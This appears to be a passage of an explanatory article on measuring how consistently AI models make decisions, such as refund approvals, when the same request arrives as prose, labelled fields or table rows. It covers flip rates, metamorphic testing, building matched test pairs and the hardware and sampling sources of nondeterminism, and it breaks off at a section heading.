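# Consistency of AI decisions when the same request arrives in different formats

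## What a format change is and how a changed decision is counted

Organisations now use AI models for many routine decisions, such as whether a shop refunds a purchase, which patient a clinic sees first, what mark a short answer earns or whether a post stays online. A decision is the discrete outcome that a system acts on, such as approve or deny, flag or pass, answer or refuse. Consistency across formats is the degree to which that outcome stays the same when only the written form of a request changes and its facts do not. The format may be prose, labelled fields, a table row or one of several file types. The channel through which the request reaches the model, such as a chat window, a file upload or a call from another program, often changes with the format. Researchers measure consistency by sending one request in two forms and comparing the decisions.

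### One refund request in three formats

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models by having them decide refund requests under written policies. One policy paraphrases the rules of Steam, an online game store. Customers can get a refund for any reason if they ask within 14 days of purchase and have played for less than 2 hours. Customers outside those limits can still ask, and the store will review the request but doesn't promise a refund. In one request, the customer bought a co-op survival game 9 days ago, has played it for 3 hours, has had no refunds in the past year, and complains that an update removed the online co-op mode advertised on the store page.

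Those facts could reach the store in at least three ways:

- A typed message: "I bought a co-op survival game nine days ago and I've played it for three hours. An update has removed the online co-op mode you advertised. I haven't had a refund in the past year. Can I have my money back?"
- Labelled fields: `genre: co-op survival; days_since_purchase: 9; hours_played: 3; refunds_past_year: 0; complaint: update removed advertised online co-op mode`
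- Row 14 in a table of 25 requests: `14, co-op survival, 9, 3, 0, update removed advertised online co-op mode`

Nothing in the policy depends on which of these the store receives. Yao and colleagues used only one format, a short fact sheet, so their results do not show an effect of format. They do show that this decision can change even when the text stays the same. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in some of four tries and denied it in others, then approved it once in six later tries. Of 310 requests that the case author wrote as possible close calls, 65 were close for the model, which approved each of them in one to three of four tries. A customer with 20 minutes of play would probably get the refund in any format, but the customer with three hours might get it in some formats and not in others.

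### From the sender to the decision

*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the path of an uploaded document into four stages: the system takes in the file, organises its content into text, has the model reason over that text, and produces an output. A slightly finer division helps to find where the three versions of the refund request can diverge.

The formats differ first in the channel they use. A typed message comes through a chat window, fields come through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and a table comes as a file. Each channel can have its own settings, and a setting that works in one channel may not work in another, even with the same model. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a test of a Google option that should force answers into a fixed structure, using prompts that asked for a different structure. The option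 worked in all 20 direct calls and in none of the 20 calls sent through Google's batch service.

A program then parses the request to extract its content. The typed message needs almost no parsing, but the table needs a parser that finds where each cell begins and ends. A stray comma in the complaint can push text into the wrong column.

Serialization then turns a record's fields into the text that the model reads, following rules that a developer chooses. *General Decision Models* (2026), a comparison of models on decision tasks, leaves plain strings as they are, writes objects and lists as compact JSON (a common notation for labelled data), and drops a missing description together with the colon before it. Another developer might write "none" or "null" instead, so if the store had no record of the customer's past refunds, the model would receive one of three different texts depending on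 the developer's choice.

The result goes into a prompt, the full text the model receives before answering. The operator usually writes the part that stays the same across requests, called the system prompt. In the refund experiments, it names the organisation, instructs the model to apply the written criteria to the verified facts, and asks for APPROVE or DENY with a one-sentence reason. Its wording can affect decisions considerably. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of retail refund cases under ambiguous policies, assigned personas to the agents, and "very helpful" agents denied significantly fewer requests than "direct" ones. So if a store's chat assistant has a warmer system prompt than its form-processing service, a difference between decisions on messages and forms may come from the system prompts rather than the format.

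Before the model processes a prompt, software cuts it into tokens, which are pieces of text. For the Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model computes its answer from the sequence of tokens, and "I've played it for three hours" and `hours_played: 3` become different sequences. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be picked. The refund experiments ran at 1.0. A tester cannot always choose the temperature, since Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value but the default, according to Anthropic's release notes.

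Zhang and colleagues gave a document system built on GPT-4o the records of two patients and asked which should get priority. When the records were in a plain text file, the system identified a leg fracture, found no clinical reason to prefer either patient, and ranked them equally. Given the same content as a CSV file (a table stored as comma-separated text), it cited the patients' employment and put Patient A first.

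After the model answers, a program has to extract the decision. In *General Decision Models*, the extraction program rejects malformed answers and does not try to repair them. This strict rule will exclude some models' answers. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that most models could include the requested JSON in their output, but only a few consistently returned the JSON alone. The operator decides whether an unreadable answer to the refund request leads to a retry, a human review or a silent denial. A readable field can also contradict the model's own explanation. In one case from *Agreement Without Alignment*, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained why a response failed a criterion and then marked the criterion as met, so a program that reads only the field would record a pass.

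Some systems have an extra step, in which a threshold turns a score into a decision. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, typically produces the score, and the operator sets the threshold. In an example from Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, two emails have spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. Both count as spam at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.95. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a content classifier that returns a score for each category of harm as well as yes-or-no flags. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide recommends using the overall flag for a first-pass decision and the scores for logging, routing and human review.

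Thresholds make small effects on scores look large. With a threshold of 0.5, a format change that moves a score from 0.52 to 0.48 reverses the decision, while one that moves a score from 0.97 to 0.93 does not. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculated how often decisions flip under a simple statistical model with the threshold at the median score. A source of variation that contributes 1% of the variance in scores flips 4.5% of decisions, and one that contributes 10% flips 14.4%.

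### Three things that people call a batch

The row among 25 belongs to an in-prompt batch, in which several records share one prompt and the model returns a decision for each. Operators do this to save money, because the instructions appear once instead of 25 times. But the model then sees other customers' requests alongside the one it is deciding. Xie and Alanwar point out that by the time a model writes its twelfth verdict, it has read the other 24 items and its own eleven earlier verdicts. In one of their examples, the small model Qwen3-4B graded a correct student answer as correct when it was the only item in the prompt, as partly correct in two random batches of 25, and as correct again in a third.

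In a batch job, the operator submits many separate requests together and collects the results later. Under OpenAI's *Batch API*, a job is a file with one request per line, up to 50,000 of them, which the company processes within 24 hours at half the usual price. Each request keeps its own prompt, so the model does not read one customer's complaint while deciding another's. The results may come back in a different order from the requests, so OpenAI advises matching them by ID. A program that relied on line order could give the three-hour customer someone else's decision, and in the log this error would look the same as a changed decision by the model.

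The provider's hardware also processes unrelated requests together, whoever sent them, in a group called a server batch. No text passes between the requests, but the size of the batch varies with how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this variation, which causes small numerical differences in the computation, as the main reason identical requests can get different outputs even at temperature 0. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation.

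A request can be in more than one kind of batch at once. For example, one line in a batch job may contain a prompt with 25 refund requests, which the provider then processes alongside other customers' prompts. An auditor who is told only that a request was run "in a batch" therefore can't tell which kind is meant.

### Counting changed decisions

The flip rate is the share of requests whose decision differs between two conditions. If the store sends 100 refund requests as messages and again as labelled fields, and 12 get different decisions, the flip rate is 12%.

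That figure alone does not show that the format changed any decisions, because a model that approves a request on Monday and denies the same request on Tuesday will produce differences between any two runs. The store needs a baseline, so it runs each format twice and measures the repeat flip rate, which is the flip rate between two runs of exactly the same request. Say that 83 requests get the same decision in all four runs. Another 7 get one decision in both message runs and the opposite decision in both field runs. For each of the remaining 10, one run differs from the other three. Each message run is the one that differs for 2 of these requests, and each field run is the one that differs for 3.

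| Comparison | Requests with different decisions |
|---|---|
| Message, run 1 against run 2 | 4 of 100 |
| Fields, run 1 against run 2 | 6 of 100 |
| Either message run against either field run | 12 of 100 |

The repeat flip rates are 4% and 6%, which average 5%. The excess flip rate is the flip rate between the formats minus that average, or 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points. In this example, it equals the share of requests that the format reliably reversed. Usually it does not, because a format can also shift a request from approval in half of its runs to approval in most of them, and such a request adds only a fraction of what a full reversal adds.

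The subtraction follows a design like the one in *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026), which studied changes in the documents available to a question-answering system, not changes of format. Answers to 400 questions disagreed in 21.1% of comparisons between the old and new document collections, and in 10.9% of comparisons when the collection stayed the same. The excess was 10.25 percentage points, so about half of the apparent effect was ordinary variation.

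Baselines differ too much between models for anyone to assume one. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) changed between two runs, but counts for individual models ranged from 0 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The baseline can account for all of an apparent effect. *Framing Matters* (2026) used harmless paraphrases as its baseline and found that making a story more vivid flipped no more decisions than paraphrasing did, while telling it in value-laden terms flipped about 21 points more. In other cases, the baseline is much smaller than the effect. For the noisiest models in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), repeating the audit changed at most 4.2% of choices, while swapping the order of the answer options flipped 38% to 73%.

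A flip rate counts changed decisions in both directions, including those that offset each other in a comparison of approval rates. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) examined whether narrative content sways rule-based decisions and found flips in 194 of 6,734 pairs, or 2.9%. Of these, 106 went from approve to deny and 88 went from deny to approve, so approvals fell by 18, less than 0.3% of all pairs.

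### Consistency without accuracy

A system that denies every refund is useless, but it is perfectly consistent, with a flip rate of zero in every format. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how repeatable an agent's outcomes are, separately from how often it succeeds. They run a task several times, take the share *p* of successes, and compute (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

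A system can also be equally accurate with two formats and still decide individual cases differently. Zhang and colleagues put medical exam questions to a document system built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It answered 55.43% correctly from Markdown files (lightly formatted text) and 57.16% from JSON files, but its decisions differed between the two formats on 16.14% of questions. Some of those differences would have appeared even if the same format had been run twice, and the figure doesn't subtract them. Rabanser and colleagues test agents with reordered fields and reworded instructions, but their robustness scores compare only overall accuracy before and after, so they miss changes in individual decisions when the gains and losses cancel out.

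For the people affected, the individual case matters most. Two customers with the same purchase date, playing time and complaint should get the same answer, whether they typed a message or filled in a form. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of two job applicants who ask an assistant the same question in different words and may get different lists of topics to study. It accepts that consistency is not always desirable, since some answers should fit the person asking. A refund decision under a fixed policy leaves little room for such tailoring.

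Format effects also make a decision harder to contest. Suppose the store tells the customer that three hours of play is too long. If the store would have approved the same request with the three hours entered in a form field, the stated reason is at best incomplete, and the customer has no way to know this.

Zhang and colleagues observe that existing test methods mostly treat the input as a single string of text, while users upload files. They tested four document systems on a set of healthcare records, built on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long. None of these is a current leading model. The systems averaged 93.05% accuracy with plain text files and 67.92% with CSV. A clinic that used CSV files but had tested only with plain text would have approved the system based on accuracy about 25 percentage points higher than it got in practice.

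## When two requests are the same, and how test pairs are built

A store may want to know whether its refund model treats messages and forms alike, but nobody has written down the right answers for close cases. The customer who played for three hours falls outside the written limits, and two experienced clerks might decide the case differently. The store can still test the model with a matched pair, which is a message and a form that state the same facts. If the model reliably approves one and denies the other, something other than the facts caused the difference, whichever decision is right. The test works only if both versions state the same facts, and most of the work of building it goes into making sure they do.

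### Checking a program without an answer key

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. To test a program, they normally need a test oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, and many programs have no practical oracle. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, describe a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, a tester can't easily confirm that a route is the shortest, but can ask for the route in the opposite direction and compare the two lengths. If the program returns a distance of 7 from A to B and 9 from B to A, the tester knows it has an error without knowing the true distance. Another example is a program that solves simultaneous equations, where swapping two equations must leave the solution unchanged.

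Chen and colleagues named the approach metamorphic testing because new test cases evolve from old ones. The rule that connects the outputs is called a metamorphic relation. Their route example also requires every connection to run both ways, because on a map with one-way streets the two lengths can differ even when the program is correct. Any claim that two formats are equivalent depends on similar conditions, which are often harder to spot.

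Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies that Chen co-wrote, divide a metamorphic test into four steps. For the refund model they would go like this:

1. Choose a source input, such as the typed refund message.
2. Transform it into a follow-up input, such as the same request as labelled fields.
3. Run the model on both.
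4. Check the relation between the outputs, which here is that the decisions match.

Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the two inputs and *D* the model's decision. The relation is that *D*(*x*₁) = *D*(*x*₂) whenever *x*₁ and *x*₂ state the same request. A tester can write this rule once and apply it to any number of requests without labeling them. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, sees this as the method's main economic advantage, since paying people to label enough examples is often not feasible.

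The idea took about twenty years to reach language software. The best-known early version is a testing method called CheckList. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tried it on commercial sentiment classifiers, which rate how positive or negative a text is. CheckList's invariance tests change something that should not affect the output. Switching place names in tweets about airlines changed the prediction of Google's classifier in 20.8% of cases. Its directional tests make a change that should move the output only one way, if at all. Adding a sentence like "You are lame" to a tweet should never make the rating more positive, but 34.6% of such additions did so with the same classifier. These systems date from 2019, so the figures are more useful as examples of the method than as evidence about current models.

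Social scientists had been using matched pairs for decades by then, in audits of hiring and housing. They send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or send two similar people to ask about the same flat. CheckList's tests with swapped personal names are similar. A format test instead keeps the person fixed and changes the form of the request, which makes it harder to build. An auditor can replace a name without touching the qualifications on a CV, whereas turning a message into fields means rewriting every fact in it. The reason for treating both versions alike also has to come from the policy that the model is applying. Discrimination law often forbids a landlord from considering the attribute that a housing audit varies, but no comparable rule requires a lender to treat a letter and a spreadsheet alike.

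### False alarms come mostly from the transformation

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest test of the method on language models, reported in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers and catalogued 191 metamorphic relations, most of which require equivalent outputs. They built a tool, LLMORPH, that implements 36 of the relations, and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. Outputs violated the relation being tested in 18% of tests on average, and the rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation.

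In one violation described in *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), GPT-4o received a sentence saying that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and a question asking what features glaciers form. It answered "unknown", which was correct because the sentence didn't include that information. After the LLMORPH tool added random spaces to the input, the model answered "cirque". The tool flagged the pair because the answers differed, without checking which was right.

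However, when the three researchers inspected more than 900 of the violations by hand, they judged about 62% to be real errors by the model. The false alarms had two main sources. Some occurred because the software that checked whether two free-text answers meant the same thing sometimes failed to match "unknown" with a similar reply. More came from transformations that changed the input too much or too little. For example, one that was meant to add a harmless misspelling changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile.

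In tests of decisions, a program can compare "approve" with "deny" exactly, and in the one task where models chose among three fixed labels, Cho and colleagues found no false alarms from the comparison. The transformation can still cause false alarms, and repeating the test does not reveal them. When the team re-ran the failed tests until each had ten runs, 46% of the false alarms caused by bad transformations failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real errors. A badly built pair gives a stable difference because its two requests are different. The excess flip rate subtracts a model's ordinary variation between runs, but it would still count this difference as a format effect.

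The method also misses errors that both versions share. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held even though the original answer was wrong.

### Strict rules and free paraphrase

One way to avoid bad transformations is to allow very few. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a formal grammar of prompt formats for its tool FormatSpread. A basic field consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Fields join into larger formats, and a list such as "Option (A), Option (B)" is a series of fields with numbered descriptors.

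Two formats are equivalent if they have the same descriptors and the same kinds of field in the same arrangement. They can differ only in their separators, spacing, capitalisation of descriptors and style of numbering. `Passage: <text>` and `PASSAGE - <text>` are therefore equivalent, but `Extract: <text>` is not equivalent to either because it uses a different descriptor. Sclar and colleagues excluded synonyms to guarantee that the meaning stays the same. They also ruled out combinations that nobody would write, such as a line break after each descriptor with no line break between fields. If a format renumbers its options from A and B to I and II, the tool changes the instruction to match.

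These rules are so strict that hardly anyone could argue that a changed answer reflects a changed question, yet the accuracy of the tested models still varied considerably. But the grammar can't turn a customer's message into a form. It can produce `hours_played: 3` and `HOURS_PLAYED - 3`, but not "I've played it for three hours".

Free paraphrase, at the other extreme, lets a tester ask a language model to rewrite any request in any style. The result usually reads well but may not mean the same thing. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) used a model to rewrite texts for testing small classifiers. Human judges found that the correct label stayed the same in 89.8% of rewrites that removed or weakened an influential word, and in 78.1% of those that inserted a distracting one. These rewrites were meant to provoke errors, so a plain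 request to rephrase would probably change the meaning less often.

Chen and Besenk filtered the results with a second model that estimated whether each version implied the other. Checking both directions matters because a summary follows from the full text even when it omits a fact that the decision depends on. They also filtered out unnatural wording. When they deleted the most influential word from film reviews, one classifier changed its answer in 17.57% of cases. Filtering reduced this to 1.71%.

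The filter also made mistakes. Judges agreed that 94.7% of the rewrites accepted by the two-way check kept their label, but they also approved many that the check had rejected. One of the paper's own examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". That pair scored 0.65 on the two-way check, far above the threshold of 0.08, although most readers would say the opinion had changed.

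A third option keeps the wording of the facts and changes only what surrounds it. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, gave two OpenAI models short statements of psychological theories and had them write programs. One template joined fixed strings into a sentence ("With … , if we … , then …"), and the other put the same strings, byte for byte, on three lines labelled HOLD FIXED, INTERVENE and REQUIRED DIRECTION. The hypothesis was that the labelled version would make the two models' programs more alike, but it did not reliably do so. The design is more useful for building pairs than the result is, because it can compare prose with labelled fields, which FormatSpread cannot, and no model rewords the facts. The words of the templates still differ, as Panossian points out, and labels, capitals and layout all change together, so an effect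 could come from any of them.

### Building a pair from one record

For ordinary decisions, the safest procedure is to write both versions from a canonical record, a single neutral statement of the request's facts, rather than writing one version from the other. Zhang and colleagues built their test documents this way, converting each case into an intermediate record before writing it out as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV.

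The tester first extracts the record. For the refund request, it might contain the same five facts as the labelled fields, with the unit for each number. If the test starts from real messages, this is the step most likely to lose information. A customer who writes "I think it was an update" is expressing doubt, and if the record leaves that out, every version built from it will too.

Next, a program renders each format from the record. Every version has to contain all the facts and look like something people really send. Zhang and colleagues required a CSV file to put each key fact in its own cell, because a whole case history in one cell is technically CSV but not a realistic test. Prose needs a template, preferably more than one. Panossian used two independently written wordings of every theory so that the result wouldn't depend on one author's phrasing. Template prose is tidier than what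 customers type, so it isolates the effect of format but leaves out the typos and digressions of real messages. The prose may also look artificial enough for a model to recognise it as a test.

Both versions of a request are tested with the same instructions. Cho and colleagues divide an input into the text and the prompt with instructions for handling it, and they transform only the text. A prompt that refers to "the customer's message" would fit one version better than the other, so the tester writes "the request below" in both. This test measures the effect of the format. A store whose chat assistant and form service have different system prompts can then test each version in its real setting, to measure the combined effect of the format and the setting on customers.

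The next step is a round-trip check, which converts each version back into a record and compares it with the original. A short program can do this exactly for JSON and CSV, but a person or a model has to read a prose message and fill in the fields again. *Data Overdose?* (2025) applies the idea by rebuilding a sentence from each fact that a model extracted from 44 scientific abstracts, then using software to score how similar the sentence is to the original. Facts with their context and facts stripped of it scored almost the same, which suggests that a general similarity score can miss the loss of an entire field. Comparing field by field is safer. If `hours_played` comes back as 2 or empty, the tester discards or repairs the pair.

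The round trip detects lost facts but not added content. The typed refund request in the first section ends with "Can I have my money back?", a question that appears in neither the fields nor the table row. All five facts would survive the round trip, so it would not reveal this difference.

For this reason, people should read a sample of the pairs without seeing the model's decisions. They should answer a narrow question, such as whether anything in one version would give a clerk following the policy a reason to decide differently. Several people should judge each pair, because readers disagree. In Chen and Besenk's study, judges assessed whether 383 rewrites kept their label and read naturally, and they reached only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

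### Where two versions stop being equivalent

Even a careful procedure can't make every pair equivalent, because some formats can't record information that others can. Suppose a lender requires an income of at least 40,000, and an applicant writes "I earn about 40,000 a year". The online form accepts only digits, so the applicant enters 40000. The income on the form exactly meets the requirement, but the message could mean 38,500. A careful clerk might approve the form but ask for a payslip after reading the message, and would be right both times. The catalogue by Cho and colleagues lists a change of numeric precision among the transformations that should leave an output unchanged, which is reasonable for many questions but not when the number is at a threshold.

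Whether a change matters can also depend on the kind of output. Zheng and colleagues use "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" as a pair that should get the same label from a classifier with three labels (positive, neutral and negative). If the system returns a score instead, the second sentence might deserve a higher one, as Cho and colleagues observe about "great" and "superb". The effect of capital letters depends on where they appear. FormatSpread correctly treats them as harmless in a field's name, but they add emphasis when a customer writes "COMPLETELY BROKEN".

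Forms also drop the order of events. "I played for three hours and then an update removed the co-op mode" describes someone who lost a feature after using it. "An update removed the co-op mode, and I've played for three hours since" describes someone who kept playing without it. A form would record both as `hours_played: 3` and the same complaint. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) includes reordering among its eight relations, but only for logically independent facts. Tone matters less for refunds than for medical triage, where a confused message could be a symptom that tick boxes would hide.

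Missing information causes a subtler problem. A customer who doesn't mention past refunds in a message may not have thought of them. An empty box on a form could mean that the store asked and the customer chose not to answer, or that a program failed to look up the number. `refunds_past_year: 0` means there were none. If a renderer turns all three into the same text, it changes the meaning of at least two.

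The format can also be evidence about the sender. If the store's system fills in `hours_played` from its logs, the figure is more reliable than a customer's memory. In the refund experiments by Yao and colleagues, the prompt told the model to apply the policy to verified facts, so a model that gave the logged figure more weight would be following instructions. In content moderation, a threat typed into a chat window may come from the person making it, while the same words in row 212 of a spreadsheet probably come from someone whose job is to review threats. It is reasonable for a system to offer help in the first case and return a label in the second.

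This kind of evidence is weak, however, because anyone can type JSON. An operator who wants the source of a fact to count should state the source. The tester can write "according to the store's records" in both versions and run the pair again. If the decisions still differ, the reliability of the source doesn't explain the difference.

### Recording the exceptions first

A different decision is justified when the policy gives a reason for it that would still make sense to someone who had never seen the request's layout. For example, the decision can differ because the message left the income uncertain, but not because the request arrived as a table. After a test, someone who wants to excuse a changed decision can almost always find an acceptable reason for it, so testers have to write down the exceptions before they run the model.

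Cho and colleagues built a simple version of this into LLMORPH. Each relation can carry a list of conditions on its inputs and outputs, and the report records any pair that fails them, so that it doesn't count as a fault. For the refund and loan examples, a tester's list might look like this:

| Difference between the versions | Example | Rule set before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Layout only | JSON or CSV with the same labels and values | The decisions must match |
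| Precision | "About 40,000" and 40000, with a minimum of 40,000 | Exclude the pair, or write "about" in both |
| Missing answer | Past refunds not mentioned, left blank, or 0 | Treat as three different requests |
| Order of events | Played before or after the update | Add the order to the record, or exclude the pair |
| Source of a fact | Customer's memory or store's log | If the fact favours the customer, the logged version must not get fewer approvals |

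The last row keeps the pair but replaces the requirement for equal decisions with a directional rule like those in CheckList, so the pair can still reveal an error. A pair with a known difference can also serve as a control. de Zarzà and colleagues included one transformation that they acknowledge does not strictly preserve meaning, alongside an unchanged version that shows how much the answers vary when the request stays the same. Such controls should be left out of the headline flip rate.

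Panossian went much further than writing a list. Before the formats were randomly assigned, he fixed the two templates, the 27 criteria for success and the sentences he would be allowed to write under each outcome, and sealed them with a public timestamp. Most operators won't need to do that much, but a dated file held by someone outside the project would serve the same purpose. If a reviewer later finds a flip that seems justified but matches nothing on the list, the flip should still be counted, with a note, and the new exception can apply from the next test onwards.

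## Why identical requests can already get different decisions

The same message sent twice sometimes gets different decisions, so the two versions in a carefully built pair can also get different decisions for reasons unrelated to format. The causes are rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, the random choice of tokens, and data the server keeps from earlier requests. A tester needs to understand these causes because some ways of repeating a request hide the variation.

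### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Language models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 1230 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1230, because each addition produces 1234, which rounds to 1230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

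The number formats computers use keep more digits or use a finer grid, but they round in the same way. Thinking Machines Lab shows that in ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Adding one set of eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

### How a busy server changes a decision

A common explanation blames parallel hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) has many cores, and if they finish in an unpredictable order, their results might be added in an unpredictable order too. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the main cause. When it repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical every time. What varies is the size of the server batch, which can change a decision in four steps:

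1. The refund request shares the hardware with three other requests at a quiet moment and with sixty at a busy one.
2. The kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, add in a different order. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. In a small one, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits a sum among several cores and then combines their partial results.
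3. The partial results round differently, so the model's scores for the possible next tokens shift in their last digits.
4. If two tokens were nearly tied for the highest score, the shift can swap them. If those tokens begin "APPROVE" and "DENY", the decision flips.

A computation is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same result whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the contents of the other requests don't matter, because batch size changes only the order in which the request's own numbers are added.

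Temperature zero does not prevent this, because the rounding may already have changed which token has the highest score. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

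Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next, so one small difference can change everything after it. Gond and colleagues compared answers that Llama-3.1-8B computed alone with answers it computed in changing batches. The two answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon after the first difference they had almost nothing in common. A model that writes out its reasoning before deciding therefore has more chances to reach a different decision on an identical request than one that answers immediately.

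### Near-ties carry most of the risk

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that models assign to tokens, which can change even when the text stays the same. They ran each test prompt 50 times alongside other exam questions, using four models and four types of GPU. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly changed, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably. The pattern was similar on every model and GPU.

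The reason is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. With only two options, the probability of approval depends on the gap *g* between the two scores:

*P*(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*))

If the options are tied, *g* is 0 and the probability is 50%. Rounding that raises *g* by 0.1 increases the probability to 52.5%. If *g* is 5, the same change increases the probability only from 99.33% to 99.39%. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the scores themselves vary by similar amounts in clear and close cases.

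Flips tend to happen where the model's top two scores are close. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared the top token when a small Qwen model processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. It changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of all positions. So a test set will show little noise if it is full of easy refunds, but may show a lot if it is full of customers just over the two-hour limit.

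The number format also affects how often the top token changes. In a separate comparison on one GPU, it changed at 320 positions with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and at 45 with float16, which rounds more finely. With 32-bit numbers it never changed.

The two studies got different results for batch size, but they also measured different things. Fu and colleagues compared repeated runs at each batch size and found that variation grew as batches got larger. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a batch with a single request and found almost no trend between batch sizes of 2 and 64. A tester can't predict the noise on a commercial service from either result.

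### Sampling adds more variation

Above temperature zero, the random pick of tokens can produce different decisions even from identical scores. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate this with a refund agent that has four possible next actions, each simplified to a single token:

| Next action | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
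| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The chance that two runs choose different actions is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For these scores it is 24% at temperature 0.5, 53% at 1 and 68% at 2.

Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Sampling gives the same tokens if the seed and the probabilities are the same. But a seed does not control the server batch, so the probabilities may still shift.

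Models differ greatly in how much sampling affects them. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. Llama-3-8B-instruct gave the same answer at least nine times on 79% of questions at temperature 0.3, but on only 50% at temperature 1.0. The larger Llama-3.3-70B did so on 98% and 94% of questions at the same temperatures. Both models are now old. The variation in answers was not visible in average accuracy here either. At temperature 1.0, the smaller model's accuracy averaged 61.6%, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points between repeats, although its answers to half of the questions were unstable by this test.

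### Cached prompts

The input for every refund request to the store begins with the same instructions and policy. To save work, a server can keep its intermediate results for that beginning and reuse them for the next request, which is called prefix caching. Reuse changes how many tokens the hardware processes at once, which can change the order in which it adds numbers.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated this effect by sending requests one at a time at temperature zero. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, in all ten set-ups. With caching on, many answers differed from the versions computed from scratch. The effect was larger for quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

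| Weights | Multi-step tasks that differed | Single maths questions whose answer text differed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 3.5% |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 44.5% |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 45.4% |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 48.0% |

These rates count a task as different if even one token changed, so they don't measure how often decisions flipped. On the maths questions, caching changed whether the final answer was correct in only 20 of 1,300 cases across five set-ups. It made 13 answers right and 7 wrong, so there was no clear effect on accuracy. The multi-step tasks differed more often partly because each involved about ten requests, and an early change could affect all the later ones.

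The arithmetic used for quantized weights caused most of the increase in tasks that differed, at least in llama.cpp, the software that ran these tests. When the experimenters ran the 4-bit weights through 16-bit arithmetic, the share of tasks that differed fell from 81.9% to 33.4%. Near-ties were only about 1.2 times as common at 3 bits as at 16, but caching shifted the gap between the top two scores 4.9 times as much.

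When the experimenters restored the cache to a known state, each method repeated its own answers exactly, although the two methods' answers still differed. The answer depended on both the request and what the server had processed before it. A log that records only the request therefore leaves out part of what determined the decision.

### What it costs to remove the noise

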